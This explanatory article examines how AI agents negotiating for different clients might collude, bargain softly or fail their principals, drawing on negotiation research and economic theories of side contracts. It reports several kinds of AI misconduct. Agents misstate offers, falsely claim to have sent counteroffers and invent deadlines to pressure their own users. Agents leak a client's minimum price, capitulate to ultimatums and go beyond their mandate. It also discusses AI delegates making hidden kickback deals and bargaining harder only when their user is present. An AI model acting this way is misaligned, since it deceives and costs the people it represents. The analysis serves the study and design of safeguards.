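# Collusion between AI delegates at the expense of their own principals

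## Delegates, principals and the bargain between them

Collusion between AI delegates is an understanding between two AI agents, each negotiating for a different person or firm, that leaves at least one of those clients worse off than loyal bargaining would have. The same worry applied to human agents long before AI. Lawyers settle cases and purchasing managers sign supply contracts for people who are not present, and the professionals on the two sides often know each other better than they know their clients. Software can now do some of this work. An AI agent here is a program built on a large language model that can send messages, make offers and accept terms without a person approving each step.

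In economics, a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how AI agents may change markets, applies the word to anyone who deploys such an agent, such as a shopper with an assistant or the company whose service agent answers the shopper. A delegate is the agent, human or AI, that negotiates for a principal, and its counterpart is the delegate on the other side.

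In the simplest case, a buyer tells her delegate what she wants and how much she will spend, and a seller briefs his. The two delegates exchange messages, and each principal then gets a short report of the sale and its price without having seen the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar arrangement. In some of its games, a simulated user could talk privately with its own agent and had to consent before a deal closed, but could not see the messages between the two agents. In 14.3% of games, the agent misbehaved towards its own user by misstating the other side's offer, claiming to have sent a counteroffer that it never sent, or pressing the user with a deadline that did not exist. Even a principal who approves the final terms may therefore be relying on a false account of the alternatives.

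### One car, two limits

Suppose the owner of a used car would sell it for as little as $10,000, and a buyer would pay up to $12,000. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst terms a principal would accept before preferring no deal. The prices in between, which both principals would prefer to no deal, make up the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit were $9,500, the zone would be empty, and a delegate that made no deal would have done its job.

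The surplus is the value that a deal creates for the two principals together, compared with no deal. Here it is $2,000. At a price P, the seller gains P − 10,000 and the buyer gains 12,000 − P, so the gains add up to 2,000 whatever P is. A price of $11,000 gives each side $1,000, while a price of $10,200 gives the seller $200 and the buyer $1,800. As long as price is the only open term, the delegates can divide the surplus or lose it by failing to agree, but they cannot increase it.

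Neither principal normally knows the other's limit, and much of haggling is guessing at it. A buyer's delegate who learned that the seller would take $10,000 could offer $10,100 and refuse to go higher. The seller still has to trust his own delegate with that number, because a delegate who does not know the limit cannot tell a poor offer from an unacceptable one.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents in supply-chain bargaining, distinguishes between agents that create value, agents that transfer it to the other side, and agents that destroy it through delay or by accepting terms that make no sense for their own side. A sale at $10,200 is a transfer because, compared with an even split, it moves $800 from the seller to the buyer without reducing their combined gain. A sale at $9,700 is a different kind of failure because it leaves the seller $300 worse off than if he had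 never sent a delegate.

### Three explanations for a low price

Suppose the seller's delegate reports a sale at $10,200. The seller is better off than with no deal and may be pleased, but three different things could have happened in the negotiation.

The delegates may have made a side contract, which is a written, spoken or tacit agreement that their principals are not part of. For example, the seller's delegate lets the car go at a low price, and the buyer's delegate repays the favour with a share of the buyer's saving or a favourable price in another client's deal next week. A delegate that sells out its principal in this way has a stake, meaning its own gain from the outcome. The stake may be a fee or a future favour. For an AI system, it might be a reward in training, the score that developers use to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. Jean Tirole's economic theory of collusion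 in organisations is based on such hidden bargains.

When the delegates have only a price to settle, the seller's loss is usually the buyer's gain, and a buyer who has just saved $800 is unlikely to question the deal. Both principals can lose from a sale inside the zone only if some of the $2,000 goes to neither of them. For example, the delegates might agree on $10,850, add a $300 "handling charge" to the buyer's bill and split the charge between themselves. The seller then receives $10,850 and the buyer pays $11,150, so each is $150 worse off than in a sale at $11,000 with no charge.

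In soft bargaining, a delegate concedes more, or agrees sooner, than its principal's interest calls for. This requires no side contract or understanding between the delegates. For example, a car buyer's delegate opens at $10,000, mentions two other cars it will see that afternoon, and raises its offer by $200. The seller's delegate accepts, although nothing in its brief obliged it to hurry. In another used-car example, from Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the seller asks $15,000, sets a minimum of $12,000, and tells her agent to reveal neither the minimum nor her eagerness to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems motivated.

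Li and Shi count several failures in those two replies. Naming the minimum is a leak. They call giving way to the ultimatum "capitulation", and an agent can capitulate without ever leaking a figure. Li and Shi trace such failures to developers training language models on human approval, which makes the models tend to defer to whoever is speaking. In a negotiation, that is the other side. If both delegates have this tendency, they may settle quickly and somewhere near the middle, which an onlooker could easily mistake for a tacit pact.

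Or the delegate may be bad at the job. It might treat the $10,000 floor as a target, or not know that similar cars sell for $11,500. Shahidi and colleagues write that people will want an AI agent, like a human one, to be capable, to know their preferences, and to act on them faithfully. An incompetent delegate lacks capability or knowledge. A delegate that has both and still gives its principal's money away is unfaithful, whether or not anyone paid it to do so.

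In *Project Swap* (2026), a trial by the AI company Anthropic, employees sent agents running on the company's Claude models to trade books with one another. The agents traded well, but the main problem was that they knew too little about their users' tastes, which each agent had to learn from a five-minute chat. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

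Other cases are harder to label. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of research on AI agents in consumer markets, describes an agent acting for a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent got a discount on the usual $1,000 price and bought the phone for $900. It seems to have forgotten the budget, which would be incompetence, but an agent too ready to close a deal would have done the same.

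### Telling them apart

The price alone doesn't show whether the delegates colluded. A sale at $10,200 may be good work by the seller's delegate if the buyer had a cheaper car in view and was about to leave. One-sided losses don't prove collusion either, because a strong delegate can exploit a weak one without its help. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have in an even match, and that weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of profit.

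A better approach to telling side contracts, incompetence and soft bargaining apart is to change the conditions and see whether the result changes. A side contract should break down once the delegates have nothing to gain from it or no way to compensate each other. A more capable model or a fuller brief should reduce incompetence. A delegate that bargains softly should hold out for more when its own principal pushes it to, since it could have done so all along.

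Pan and colleagues' experiments give a partial check of this kind. They ran the same negotiations with and without a simulated user whom one of the agents could consult, and kept that user's preferences fixed. Agents with a user generally bargained harder and won payouts 13.7% higher on average, so agents working alone had been settling for less than they could have won. The gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies that left everything to the agent, so an audience alone did not produce it. This is some evidence of soft bargaining, but it is not conclusive, because another language model played the user and may have added some bargaining skill of its own.

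The same study includes an offer that resembles a side contract. An agent negotiating an hourly rate for an engineer proposed to come down to $100 in exchange for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not among the terms open to negotiation. But the extra work would have gone to the engineer, and the agent itself stood to gain nothing. Pan and colleagues classify the offer as a breach of scope.

Outside the laboratory, observers can often see only the result of a negotiation. In June 2026 a car dealer withdrew a buy-back offer that its chatbot had made to a customer, saying it was too good, as Hughes reported in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (2026). Hughes considered the offer reasonable. The dealer and Hughes therefore disagreed about whether the chatbot had conceded too much, which has to be settled before asking why it might have done so.

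### Delegates already at work

Parts of the car example are already in commercial use. In July 2025 Google began rolling out a search feature to all users in the United States that telephones local businesses, such as pet groomers, to ask about prices and availability (Stein, 2025, *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*). Google's instructions (2025), published that November and updated in July 2026, cover calls to shops about stock and discounts, after which the user receives a summary by text or email. These calls collect terms but do not negotiate them. Even so, the user is already in the principal's position, receiving a summary instead of hearing the conversation.

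Other services bargain outright. Pine AI, where Bojie Li works, disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by phone for its customers. Grok Bot calls businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who bear legal responsibility for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). CarEdge offers automated negotiation to car buyers; Kern interviewed its chief executive for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (2026). Companies already use agents to negotiate contracts with suppliers, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes. Individuals can also run their own agents. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a developer whose agent, running on the open-source program OpenClaw, negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by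 email while he slept.

Many of these delegates still deal with a person. But PYMNTS notes that businesses have put AI agents on their own customer-service lines, so a caller's agent may reach a company's agent with no human on the call. Anthropic has deliberately arranged for agents to deal with each other, with real goods changing hands, in *Project Deal* and the later *Project Swap*. The company has also been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome, according to a Financial Times report that Colliander (2026) relays in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. It is weighing, among other things, how often an agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

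The book trial shows why those choices are difficult. Anthropic told some agents to be ruthless and others to make sure everybody got a book they liked. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their own user's list so that every agent could get one. They were following instructions, but without the instruction the same concession would have been soft bargaining. If the agents had traded it for some advantage of their own, it would have been a side contract.

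When does cooperation between two delegates stop serving the people they represent? Does the evidence from AI agents so far show collusion, or something weaker? Collusion and weaker failures call for different remedies. A principal who suspects a side contract will want to know what the delegate stands to gain and whom it deals with repeatedly. Knowing this will not help a principal whose delegate has no stake and merely gives in too soon.

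## When cooperation between delegates helps the principals and when it costs them

Two delegates who cooperate can leave both principals better off, but usually only if they are negotiating over more than price. *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (Walton and McKersie, 1991), a study of union bargaining first published in 1965, distinguishes two activities within the same negotiation. Distributive bargaining is the contest over how to divide a limited amount, while integrative bargaining is the search for terms that increase the two sides' combined gain.

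Negotiators also try to change how the two sides feel about each other, and they bargain with their own side over what to demand and when to give way. Walsh recounts in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* that McKersie learned about these internal talks from Seymour Kahan of the United Automobile Workers, who kept him out of the union's meetings but agreed to talk to him after each one. A delegate therefore has to maintain relationships with both its principal and its counterpart, and a concession that improves one can damage the other.

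### Two issues and a friendly compromise

Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price for some machinery but not on the delivery date or the payment date. The buyer needs the machines soon, so winning on delivery is worth 8 points to her and winning on payment is worth 3. The seller is short of cash, so delivery is worth 3 points to him and payment is worth 8. If they split an issue evenly, each gets half the points they would get for winning it.

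| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer wins both issues | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Buyer wins A, seller wins B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Both issues split down the middle | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Seller wins A, buyer wins B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Seller wins both issues | 0 | 11 | 11 |

In logrolling, each side concedes an issue it cares about less in return for one it cares about more, within a single deal. Here the buyer's delegate concedes the payment date in return for early delivery, and each principal gets 8 points. No other agreement gives the two principals as many points in total.

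Splitting both issues gives each principal 5.5 points instead of 8. It looks just as fair, because each side gives up half of each issue and neither does better than the other, and the delegates can part on good terms.

The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that cannot be improved for one principal without hurting the other. The 8–8 trade is on it, but the split is not. The two lopsided deals are also on it, because any change that helped the loser would hurt the winner. A delegate could therefore reach the frontier while getting nothing for its principal.

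### Two sets of payoffs for the same moves

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) work out when cooperation between agents benefits their principals. In a delegation game, only the agents act, and each combination of their actions gives one set of payoffs to the agents and another to their principals. An agent may want something different from what its principal wants.

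In one example, two self-driving cars, each with a passenger, choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own payoffs, and the first passenger prefers the beachfront.

| Choice of road | Cars' payoffs | Total | Passengers' payoffs | Total |
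|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Car 1 motorway, car 2 beachfront | 6 and 2 | 8 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 motorway | 2 and 6 | 8 | 4 and 6 | 10 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 |

Each car gets more from the motorway whatever the other car does, so two cars that choose separately both take it. The passengers then get 5 in total when they could have had 10. The difference between the best result available to the principals and the one they get is their welfare regret.

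If the cars cooperate to avoid congestion, they raise their total payoff from 6 to 8. They can do this by sending either car along the beachfront. The passengers get 10 from one arrangement and only 6 from the other, but the cars' payoffs give them no reason to choose the one that is better for the passengers.

In this game the passengers gain a little either way because they also dislike congestion, but this isn't true of every game. The two delegates who split a handling charge on a car sale gain nothing from an honest sale, so the better they work together, the more surely both principals lose. In the extreme case, where each agent wants the exact opposite of what its principal wants and the payoffs are on the same scale, the best outcome for the agents is the worst for the principals.

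Sourbut and colleagues use two separate measures. One is individual alignment, the similarity between an agent's preferences and its own principal's. To calculate it, they put the agent's and principal's payoffs on a common scale and convert the distance between them to a score from 0 (opposite preferences) to 1 (identical preferences). In their worked example, the first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.

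Collective capability measures how much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid. If each car responds as well as it can to the other, the cars may do no better than their congested total of 6 at a score of 0, but they are guaranteed at least 7 at a score of 0.5 and reach 8 at a score of 1. Individual capability, an agent's skill at pursuing its own aims given what the others do, is measured separately.

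These measures roughly match the explanations for a low price in the used-car sale. An incompetent delegate has low individual capability. One that bargains softly because it values agreement more than its principal does is imperfectly aligned. Delegates with a side contract are misaligned and have enough collective capability to act on it.

### What cooperation can and cannot guarantee

Agents with perfect individual and collective capability always reach their own highest total payoff. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if each agent is also perfectly aligned with its own principal, the outcome lies on the principals' Pareto frontier, meaning that no other outcome would help one principal without hurting the other. If there were such an outcome, it would also raise the agents' total payoff, because aligned agents rank outcomes as their principals do, and the agents would already have chosen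 it.

Even this does not guarantee the best total for the principals, because an agent can rank every outcome as its principal does and still give the differences between outcomes more or less weight. In the machinery example, suppose the seller's delegate counts each of the seller's points ten times. The logrolling trade is then worth 80 + 8 = 88 to the two delegates together, while giving the seller both issues is worth 110. Delegates who maximise their joint total will choose the second deal. It is on the frontier, but the principals get 11 points between them instead of 16, and the buyer gets none, even though her delegate shares her preferences perfectly.

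The main theorem in the paper combines these effects in an upper limit on the principals' regret:

regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the cost of misalignment, where IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals and K is a constant. The square bracket is the agents' own loss. Its first part, w₀ − w_ε, comes from individual mistakes, and its second part comes from failing to cooperate. In the second part, CC is collective capability, w* is the agents' best possible welfare, and w₀ is the worst welfare they would get if each agent played its best response to the others. The factor r* converts the agents' units into the principals', and R allows for the mismatched weights just described. Better cooperation shrinks the square bracket but does not change the misalignment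 term.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, including collective capability, and alignment mattered more than capability. But the agents' misalignment in these random games had no particular direction, whereas a delegate that can earn a kickback has a specific reason to prefer deals that cost its principal money. The simulations are therefore weak reassurance about side contracts.

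The model also assumes that each principal has exactly one agent and takes no action of its own, so it does not cover a user who steps in halfway through. An AI agent's payoffs represent whatever preferences its behaviour expresses, so the agent need not enjoy or own anything.

### Loyal delegates who fail both principals

Delegates that are loyal to their principals but don't cooperate with each other can harm them just as much. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Their two agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and make no individual mistakes. Yet in the game's only equilibrium, the principals' loss can be arbitrarily close to the full gap between the worst and best conceivable results.

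The machinery deal can work the same way. Suppose each delegate can be frank or guarded about which issue matters more to its principal. Two frank delegates find the trade, and each principal gets 8 points. Two guarded delegates cannot find it, so they split both issues, and each principal gets 5.5. If only the buyer's delegate is frank, the seller's delegate pretends that delivery matters greatly to the seller too, and wins all of the payment issue and half of the delivery issue. The seller gets 9.5 and the buyer gets 4.

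A loyal delegate will therefore be guarded, because this gets its principal 9.5 instead of 8 against a frank counterpart and 5.5 instead of 4 against a guarded one. When both delegates are guarded, each principal gets 5.5, the same as they got from the friendly compromise. Principals who see only the final terms cannot tell whether their delegates were too suspicious of each other or too eager to agree. Telling the delegates to fight harder would help only in the second case, and only if they responded by looking for a better trade.

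### What happens when people are friendly

Human negotiators can also build better relationships while reaching worse deals. Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008), in *Relational accommodation in negotiation*, asked strangers to negotiate a simulated employment deal inside a company. Some read that the company was egalitarian and others that it was hierarchical. Pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals but built more relational capital, the trust and goodwill between negotiators. Curhan and colleagues call this combination relational accommodation. Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008), in *Negotiators who give too much*, link anxiety about relationships to economic costs in both distributive and integrative bargaining.

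*The Best of Both Worlds?* (Acar-Burkay, Schei and Warlop, 2020) reports an experiment in which 216 business students played company representatives negotiating a patent licence. Each pair had to agree on a fee, a duration and a royalty rate, and each person saw only their own side's profit chart. The fee mattered most to the seller and the royalty most to the buyer, so both could gain by trading concessions on those two issues (logrolling). Every point one side gained on duration came from the other. Taking the middle option on all three issues would have earned a pair 4,000 in joint profit, and the best possible trade would have earned 5,200.

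Some students received management instructions to maximise their own profit, and others received instructions to maximise the joint profit. Each student's chance of winning a tablet computer depended on how well they met their assigned goal.

| Pair | Average joint profit | Relational capital |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative negotiators | 4,482 | 10.64 |
| Two individualistic negotiators | 4,484 | 9.16 |
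| One of each | 4,726 | 10.06 |

Two people who both wanted the highest joint profit did no better at reaching it than two people who each wanted the most for themselves. Both kinds of pair captured about 40% of the possible improvement over the middle options, and mixed pairs captured about 60%. However, the cooperative pairs liked and trusted each other more.

Recordings of the talks suggest why. Cooperative pairs spent the most time on the relationship, talking about trust or working together again, while mixed pairs did the most problem-solving, such as asking about priorities and offering trades. The cooperative pairs seem to have done too little of the work needed to find a trade. The experiment does not show that they simply rushed to a compromise, because they did not talk about compromise more than the other pairs did.

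Friendliness does not always have this effect. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that negotiators who cared about the other side solved more problems and reached better joint outcomes than selfish ones, unless they had little resistance to yielding. A negotiator with high resistance wants a good result for the other side but won't sacrifice their own side's interests to get it, so two such negotiators have to keep looking until they find terms that satisfy both.

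The two studies are not fully consistent. The meta-analysis found that cooperative motives helped even in studies that left resistance to yielding unknown, while Acar-Burkay and colleagues also left it unspecified and found no benefit. Both results still count against expecting goodwill alone to produce a good deal. For AI delegates, they are only a reason to investigate, since language models' performance in bargaining over several issues needs its own evidence.

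### Why both principals cannot lose over price alone

In the used-car sale, where the limits were $10,000 and $12,000, the price only divides the surplus, so any money one principal loses through soft bargaining goes to the other. If both delegates are soft, their concessions may cancel out. As long as the sale goes through and the principals keep all the money, they cannot both do worse than they would have with loyal delegates.

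Every price between the two limits is on the Pareto frontier, since a change that helps the buyer hurts the seller, so delegates who call a price "win-win" are still dividing $2,000. Luban (1985) makes the general point in *Bargaining and Compromise* that looking for positive-sum games is different from looking for Pareto-optimal outcomes, because the frontier may be zero-sum at every point.

The argument depends on a sale being worthwhile. If the seller's minimum is $10,000, the buyer's maximum is $9,500, and the delegates settle on $9,750 because neither wants to walk away, the seller gets $250 less than his minimum and the buyer pays $250 more than her maximum. Softness alone has then hurt both principals. When a sale is worthwhile, softness can also help both principals if tougher delegates would have held out until the deal collapsed.

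### Other ways for both to lose

Both principals can lose on a worthwhile sale if part of the surplus goes to someone else. The delegates may take it as a side payment, or it may go to a platform or an unnecessary middleman. An honest fee also comes out of the surplus, but the principal agreed to pay it and received a service in return.

A deal with several issues can fall inside the frontier without the lost points going to the delegates or anyone else, as the 5.5–5.5 split did. The buyer got her machines later than she needed them, and the seller got his money late. Searching the delegates' accounts would not reveal this loss.

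Losses can also spread over a series of cases. Suppose the same two delegates handle two car sales in which loyal bargaining would produce a price of $11,000 each time. In the first, the seller's delegate accepts $10,200. In the second, for different clients, the buyer's delegate pays $11,800. The average price is still $11,000, but each delegate has cost one of its own clients $800, and the two clients who gained don't have to compensate the two who lost. Delegates can produce this pattern deliberately through cross-deal trading, in which a delegate gives way in one principal's case in exchange for a gain in another's.

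Delegates can also agree, openly or not, to spare each other trouble at both principals' expense. Suppose they settle on a fair price of $11,000 for a car but skip the inspection and the paperwork. A mechanic would have found a worn timing belt that costs $400 to replace, and when the belt breaks, the buyer pays $2,500 for the engine. The seller's delegate never files the notice of sale, so the seller pays $120 for another month's insurance on a car he no longer owns.

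Leaked information has a less predictable effect. If the seller's delegate reveals the lowest price the seller would accept, the buyer usually gains. Both principals are at risk when the information remains available after the negotiation. If the delegates exchange limits and then fail to agree, each principal may later deal with other people who have learned what that principal would accept. A lender or an insurer who obtains the conversation may also use it against either of them.

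### Telling joint gains from collusion

A delegate that has given something away can nearly always claim that it was looking for a deal that suited everyone. Four checks help decide whether to believe that claim, though each can give the wrong answer.

Howard Raiffa's post-settlement settlement, which he named in *Post-settlement settlements*, is a practical way to check whether a deal is on the frontier. Before carrying out an agreement, the parties ask each other whether they can improve it, as Weiss describes in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*. With AI delegates, the principals could give their priorities to a separate program and keep the original deal unless the program finds one that both prefer. In the machinery example, the program would find the logrolling trade at once.

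Finding a better deal does not show that the delegates colluded. The self-interested pairs in Acar-Burkay and colleagues' experiment were competing with each other, and they still fell more than 700 short of a possible 5,200. A delegate can also betray its principal with a deal that is on the frontier. If the buyer's delegate gives up both issues in return for a favour next month, the 0–11 result passes the check. When the delegates negotiate only price, every deal in the zone passes, so the check cannot detect collusion. The check also requires principals to know and report their own priorities.

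The two principals' gains should add up to the surplus that their deal created. If they fall $300 short, somebody should be able to account for the difference. An outside standard is useful for the division between the principals. Luban mentions the blue book, a guide to used-car prices, as one that negotiators can agree to consult.

The accounts of a deal are good at revealing payments between delegates, but they don't show a promise of easier terms for some future client. The division of the surplus is also an unreliable sign of collusion. An uneven division may only reflect a buyer's better alternatives, and an even one can still be bad for both principals. In the machinery example, the worst agreement in the table divides the surplus evenly, with 3 points for each principal. Measuring how much worse off a delegate left its principal requires a benchmark for what loyal bargaining would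 have achieved.

One test of a deal between delegates is whether each principal would approve it after reading the whole exchange. The principals need the whole exchange because a delegate's own report may be false, as it sometimes was in Pan and colleagues' games. Delegates who have arranged a kickback would not want either principal to read how they did it.

A principal may approve a poor deal because nobody has shown her a better one. Liking and trust between negotiators don't reliably indicate a good deal either. In the patent negotiations, they had almost no correlation with how much a pair earned.

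Principals can also make the opposite mistake and reject a reasonable deal. A seller who reads that the buyer would have paid $12,000 may refuse to ratify $11,000, and a buyer who reads that the seller would have taken $10,000 may refuse too. Each would be judging the deal by the other side's limit, which their own delegate didn't know when it agreed. A fairer test is whether the principal would have told the delegate to accept, knowing what the delegate knew at the time and every promise the delegates had made to each other.

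**Would the delegate have agreed with an unfamiliar counterpart?** A side contract often depends on the delegates meeting again, since a delegate gains little by doing a favour for someone who can never return it. If a delegate concedes $800 to a regular counterpart and nothing to a stranger in the same position, the principal is entitled to know why. With an AI delegate, an investigator can rerun the negotiation with the counterpart's name and history removed.

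A delegate that gives in to everyone will pass this check. Curhan and colleagues' negotiators were strangers, and those in the egalitarian company still settled for less. Some loyal delegates will fail it, because familiarity can also help the principals. Two delegates who have learned to trust each other can be frank about their priorities and find the 8–8 trade, where strangers would stay guarded and split the issues. It is also unclear what would count as an unfamiliar counterpart when both delegates are copies of the same model, since they may never have exchanged a message but are likely to react in much the same way.

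### When a lost deal pays off later

All of these checks become harder to apply when the principals will go on dealing with each other. *Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) reports six studies comparing people who negotiated a wage with people who received a fixed offer. Negotiating could reduce people's later effort at work, even when the talks had room for joint gains or took place face to face. People who had negotiated saw their relationship with the other side as more of a conflict, which explained the link between negotiating and poorer work. A homeowner who negotiates a lower price with a landscaper may therefore get poorer work on the garden.

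Hart and Schweitzer's results show that the terms of a deal can be a poor measure of its value, particularly for services, where most of the work comes after the agreement. They do not show that negotiating softly is better than negotiating hard, because the comparison was between negotiating and not negotiating.

Suppose a caterer's delegate accepts $800 less for an order than a restaurant would have paid. The restaurant then gives the caterer three more orders, each worth $400 in profit, which it would otherwise have offered to her competitors. She is $400 better off overall. An investigator who looked only at the first order would see that the restaurant received most of the surplus and that the delegate would not have made the same concession to a stranger, but neither fact would be a sign of disloyalty.

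The best safeguard here is for the delegate to ask the caterer beforehand. She can decide whether the restaurant's goodwill is worth $800 and check later whether the orders arrived. A delegate that didn't need her consent could excuse almost any concession as an investment in the relationship.

It also matters who benefits from the goodwill. If the restaurant sends its next three orders to the caterer, she gets something for her money. If the restaurant's delegate instead repays the favour by giving better terms to another of her delegate's clients, she has paid $800 for a relationship that belongs to her delegate. The delegates' messages about the first order could be identical in both cases.

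## Side contracts in the economics of organisations

Economists have studied behaviour like that of a delegate who spends a client's money on goodwill for itself inside firms since the 1980s. They asked what an employer must pay to stop two of its employees from making a private deal at its expense. Jean Tirole published the standard model in 1986, and Mookherjee's survey *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) covers it. The model has only one principal, so it needs some adapting to fit a negotiation.

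### Evidence that a supervisor can hide

The owner of a workshop can see how much a worker produces but not how hard he works. Output also depends on conditions that only the worker knows, such as the quality of the materials. When conditions are good, he can claim they are bad, get a lower target and meet it with less effort.

In an invented example, each unit of output sells for $1, good conditions add 12 units, and an effort of a costs the worker a²/72 dollars. The best effort is 36, because beyond that another unit of effort costs him more than the $1 it produces. In bad conditions, the owner asks for the output that an effort of 36 would produce and pays $18, which just covers the worker's cost. In good conditions, the worker can reach the same output with an effort of 24, which costs him only $8, so he would keep $10 of the $18.

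To get full effort in good conditions, the owner must leave the worker at least as well off as he would be if he pretended conditions were bad. That means paying him $10 more than his effort costs. Economists call this $10 an information rent, because he earns it only by knowing something the owner doesn't.

The owner now hires a supervisor. She either obtains proof of the conditions, such as a test of the materials, or finds nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it. If she reports proof of good conditions, the owner can demand full effort for $18, and the worker loses his rent. If she says she found nothing, he keeps it. The worker has no reason to want proof of bad conditions hidden, since he earns no rent when conditions are bad.

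A supervisor on a fixed salary gains nothing by reporting what she finds, but the worker loses $10 if she does, so he will offer her part of that money to stay silent. Tirole assumes that they can make a binding agreement, that the owner cannot see it, and that the worker knows exactly what proof the supervisor holds.

### The price of an honest report

A bribe is usually worth less to the recipient than it costs the payer. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the theory to an agency that regulates a monopoly, and assumed that the firm must spend $(1 + λ) to give the agency something worth $1. The extra λ covers the legal risk and the inefficiency of paying in favours. The share of the firm's spending that reaches the agency as value is k = 1/(1 + λ).

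Let R be the worker's rent and B the supervisor's bonus for reporting proof of good conditions. The worker will pay at most R for her silence, so she can receive at most kR. If B is smaller than kR, some bribe leaves them both better off. The owner therefore prevents the bargain only if

B ≥ kR.

With R = 10 and k = 0.6, the bonus must be at least $6. If it were only $5, the worker could pay a bribe of $9, of which $5.40 would reach the supervisor. She would be 40 cents better off than if she reported, and he would keep $1 that he would otherwise have lost. With a bonus of $6, even a bribe of the full $10 would give her no more than reporting would.

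The owner still gains $4 by paying $6 to save $10. But as k rises towards 1, this gain shrinks to zero. Anything that makes bribes harder to pay is therefore worth money to the owner, even if nobody ever detects a bribe.

Bribes in organisations are seldom cash, since cash is easy to use as evidence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper from the year before the standard model, lists other forms a bribe can take. Workers can spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors can hire the officials who used to deal with them. An employer may see the favour but be unable to prove it was a bribe, because the contractor can say it hired the official for his talent.

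### Shrinking the rent

The owner can also reduce the bonus by making the evidence less valuable to hide. The worker's rent comes from the target for bad conditions, so he gains less by pretending conditions are bad if the owner lowers that target. The lower target also reduces output when conditions really are bad.

In this example, conditions are good half the time and the supervisor finds proof half the time, so the four possible cases are equally likely. When conditions are bad and there is proof, the owner can ask for full effort and pay no rent. Each of the other three cases carries a cost. When conditions are bad and there is no proof, the owner loses some output. When conditions are good and there is no proof, the worker keeps his rent. When conditions are good and there is proof, the owner must pay the supervisor a bonus, unless the supervisor is honest. The totals below add up these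 three costs, in dollars.

| Effort needed for the target | Value lost | Worker's rent | Bonus at k = 0.6 | Total, honest supervisor | Total, supervisor open to bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 8 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 8 | 11.6 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 1.2 | 10 | 11.2 |

Even with an honest supervisor, the owner would lower the target from 36 to 24 to save on the worker's rent. The threat of bribery makes 18 the cheapest target in the table, so the workshop produces less even though nobody pays a bribe.

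Laffont and Tirole find the same effect in regulation. The government gives a monopoly weaker incentives to cut costs so that the monopoly has less to gain by winning over its regulator, which leads to lower output and higher prices. They call visible collusion the tip of an iceberg, since the larger, hidden part is the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. Tirole explains some bureaucracy as a way to prevent collusion. For example, a foreman may know that a worker deserves a day off but have no power to grant it, because a foreman with that power could sell days off to workers.

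The same thing can happen in a negotiation. A principal who fears side deals might forbid her delegate from trading one issue for another. In the machinery example, this would protect her from a corrupt trade, but she would also lose the honest trade that gave each side 8 points.

### Contracts that leave nothing to bribe for

Much of the later theory covers only collusion-proof contracts, under which the supervisor and the worker cannot gain from a side contract. Economists can make this restriction without assuming honesty, because if a contract would lead to bribes, the owner can usually predict the outcome and write it into the official contract. The owner then pays the supervisor directly what the bribe would have given her, which avoids any loss in transferring the bribe.

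A principal sometimes does best to allow side contracts. Raising money through taxes has its own costs, and Laffont and Tirole note that a government might do best to let an interest group reward the agency if private payments cost less. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) consider a supervisor who can take bribes and extort money. A bonus for reporting misconduct gives her a reason to threaten innocent workers. They find that the best design may allow bribery, because a bribe at least acts as a fine on a worker who has behaved badly, but never allows extortion, because it penalises good behaviour.

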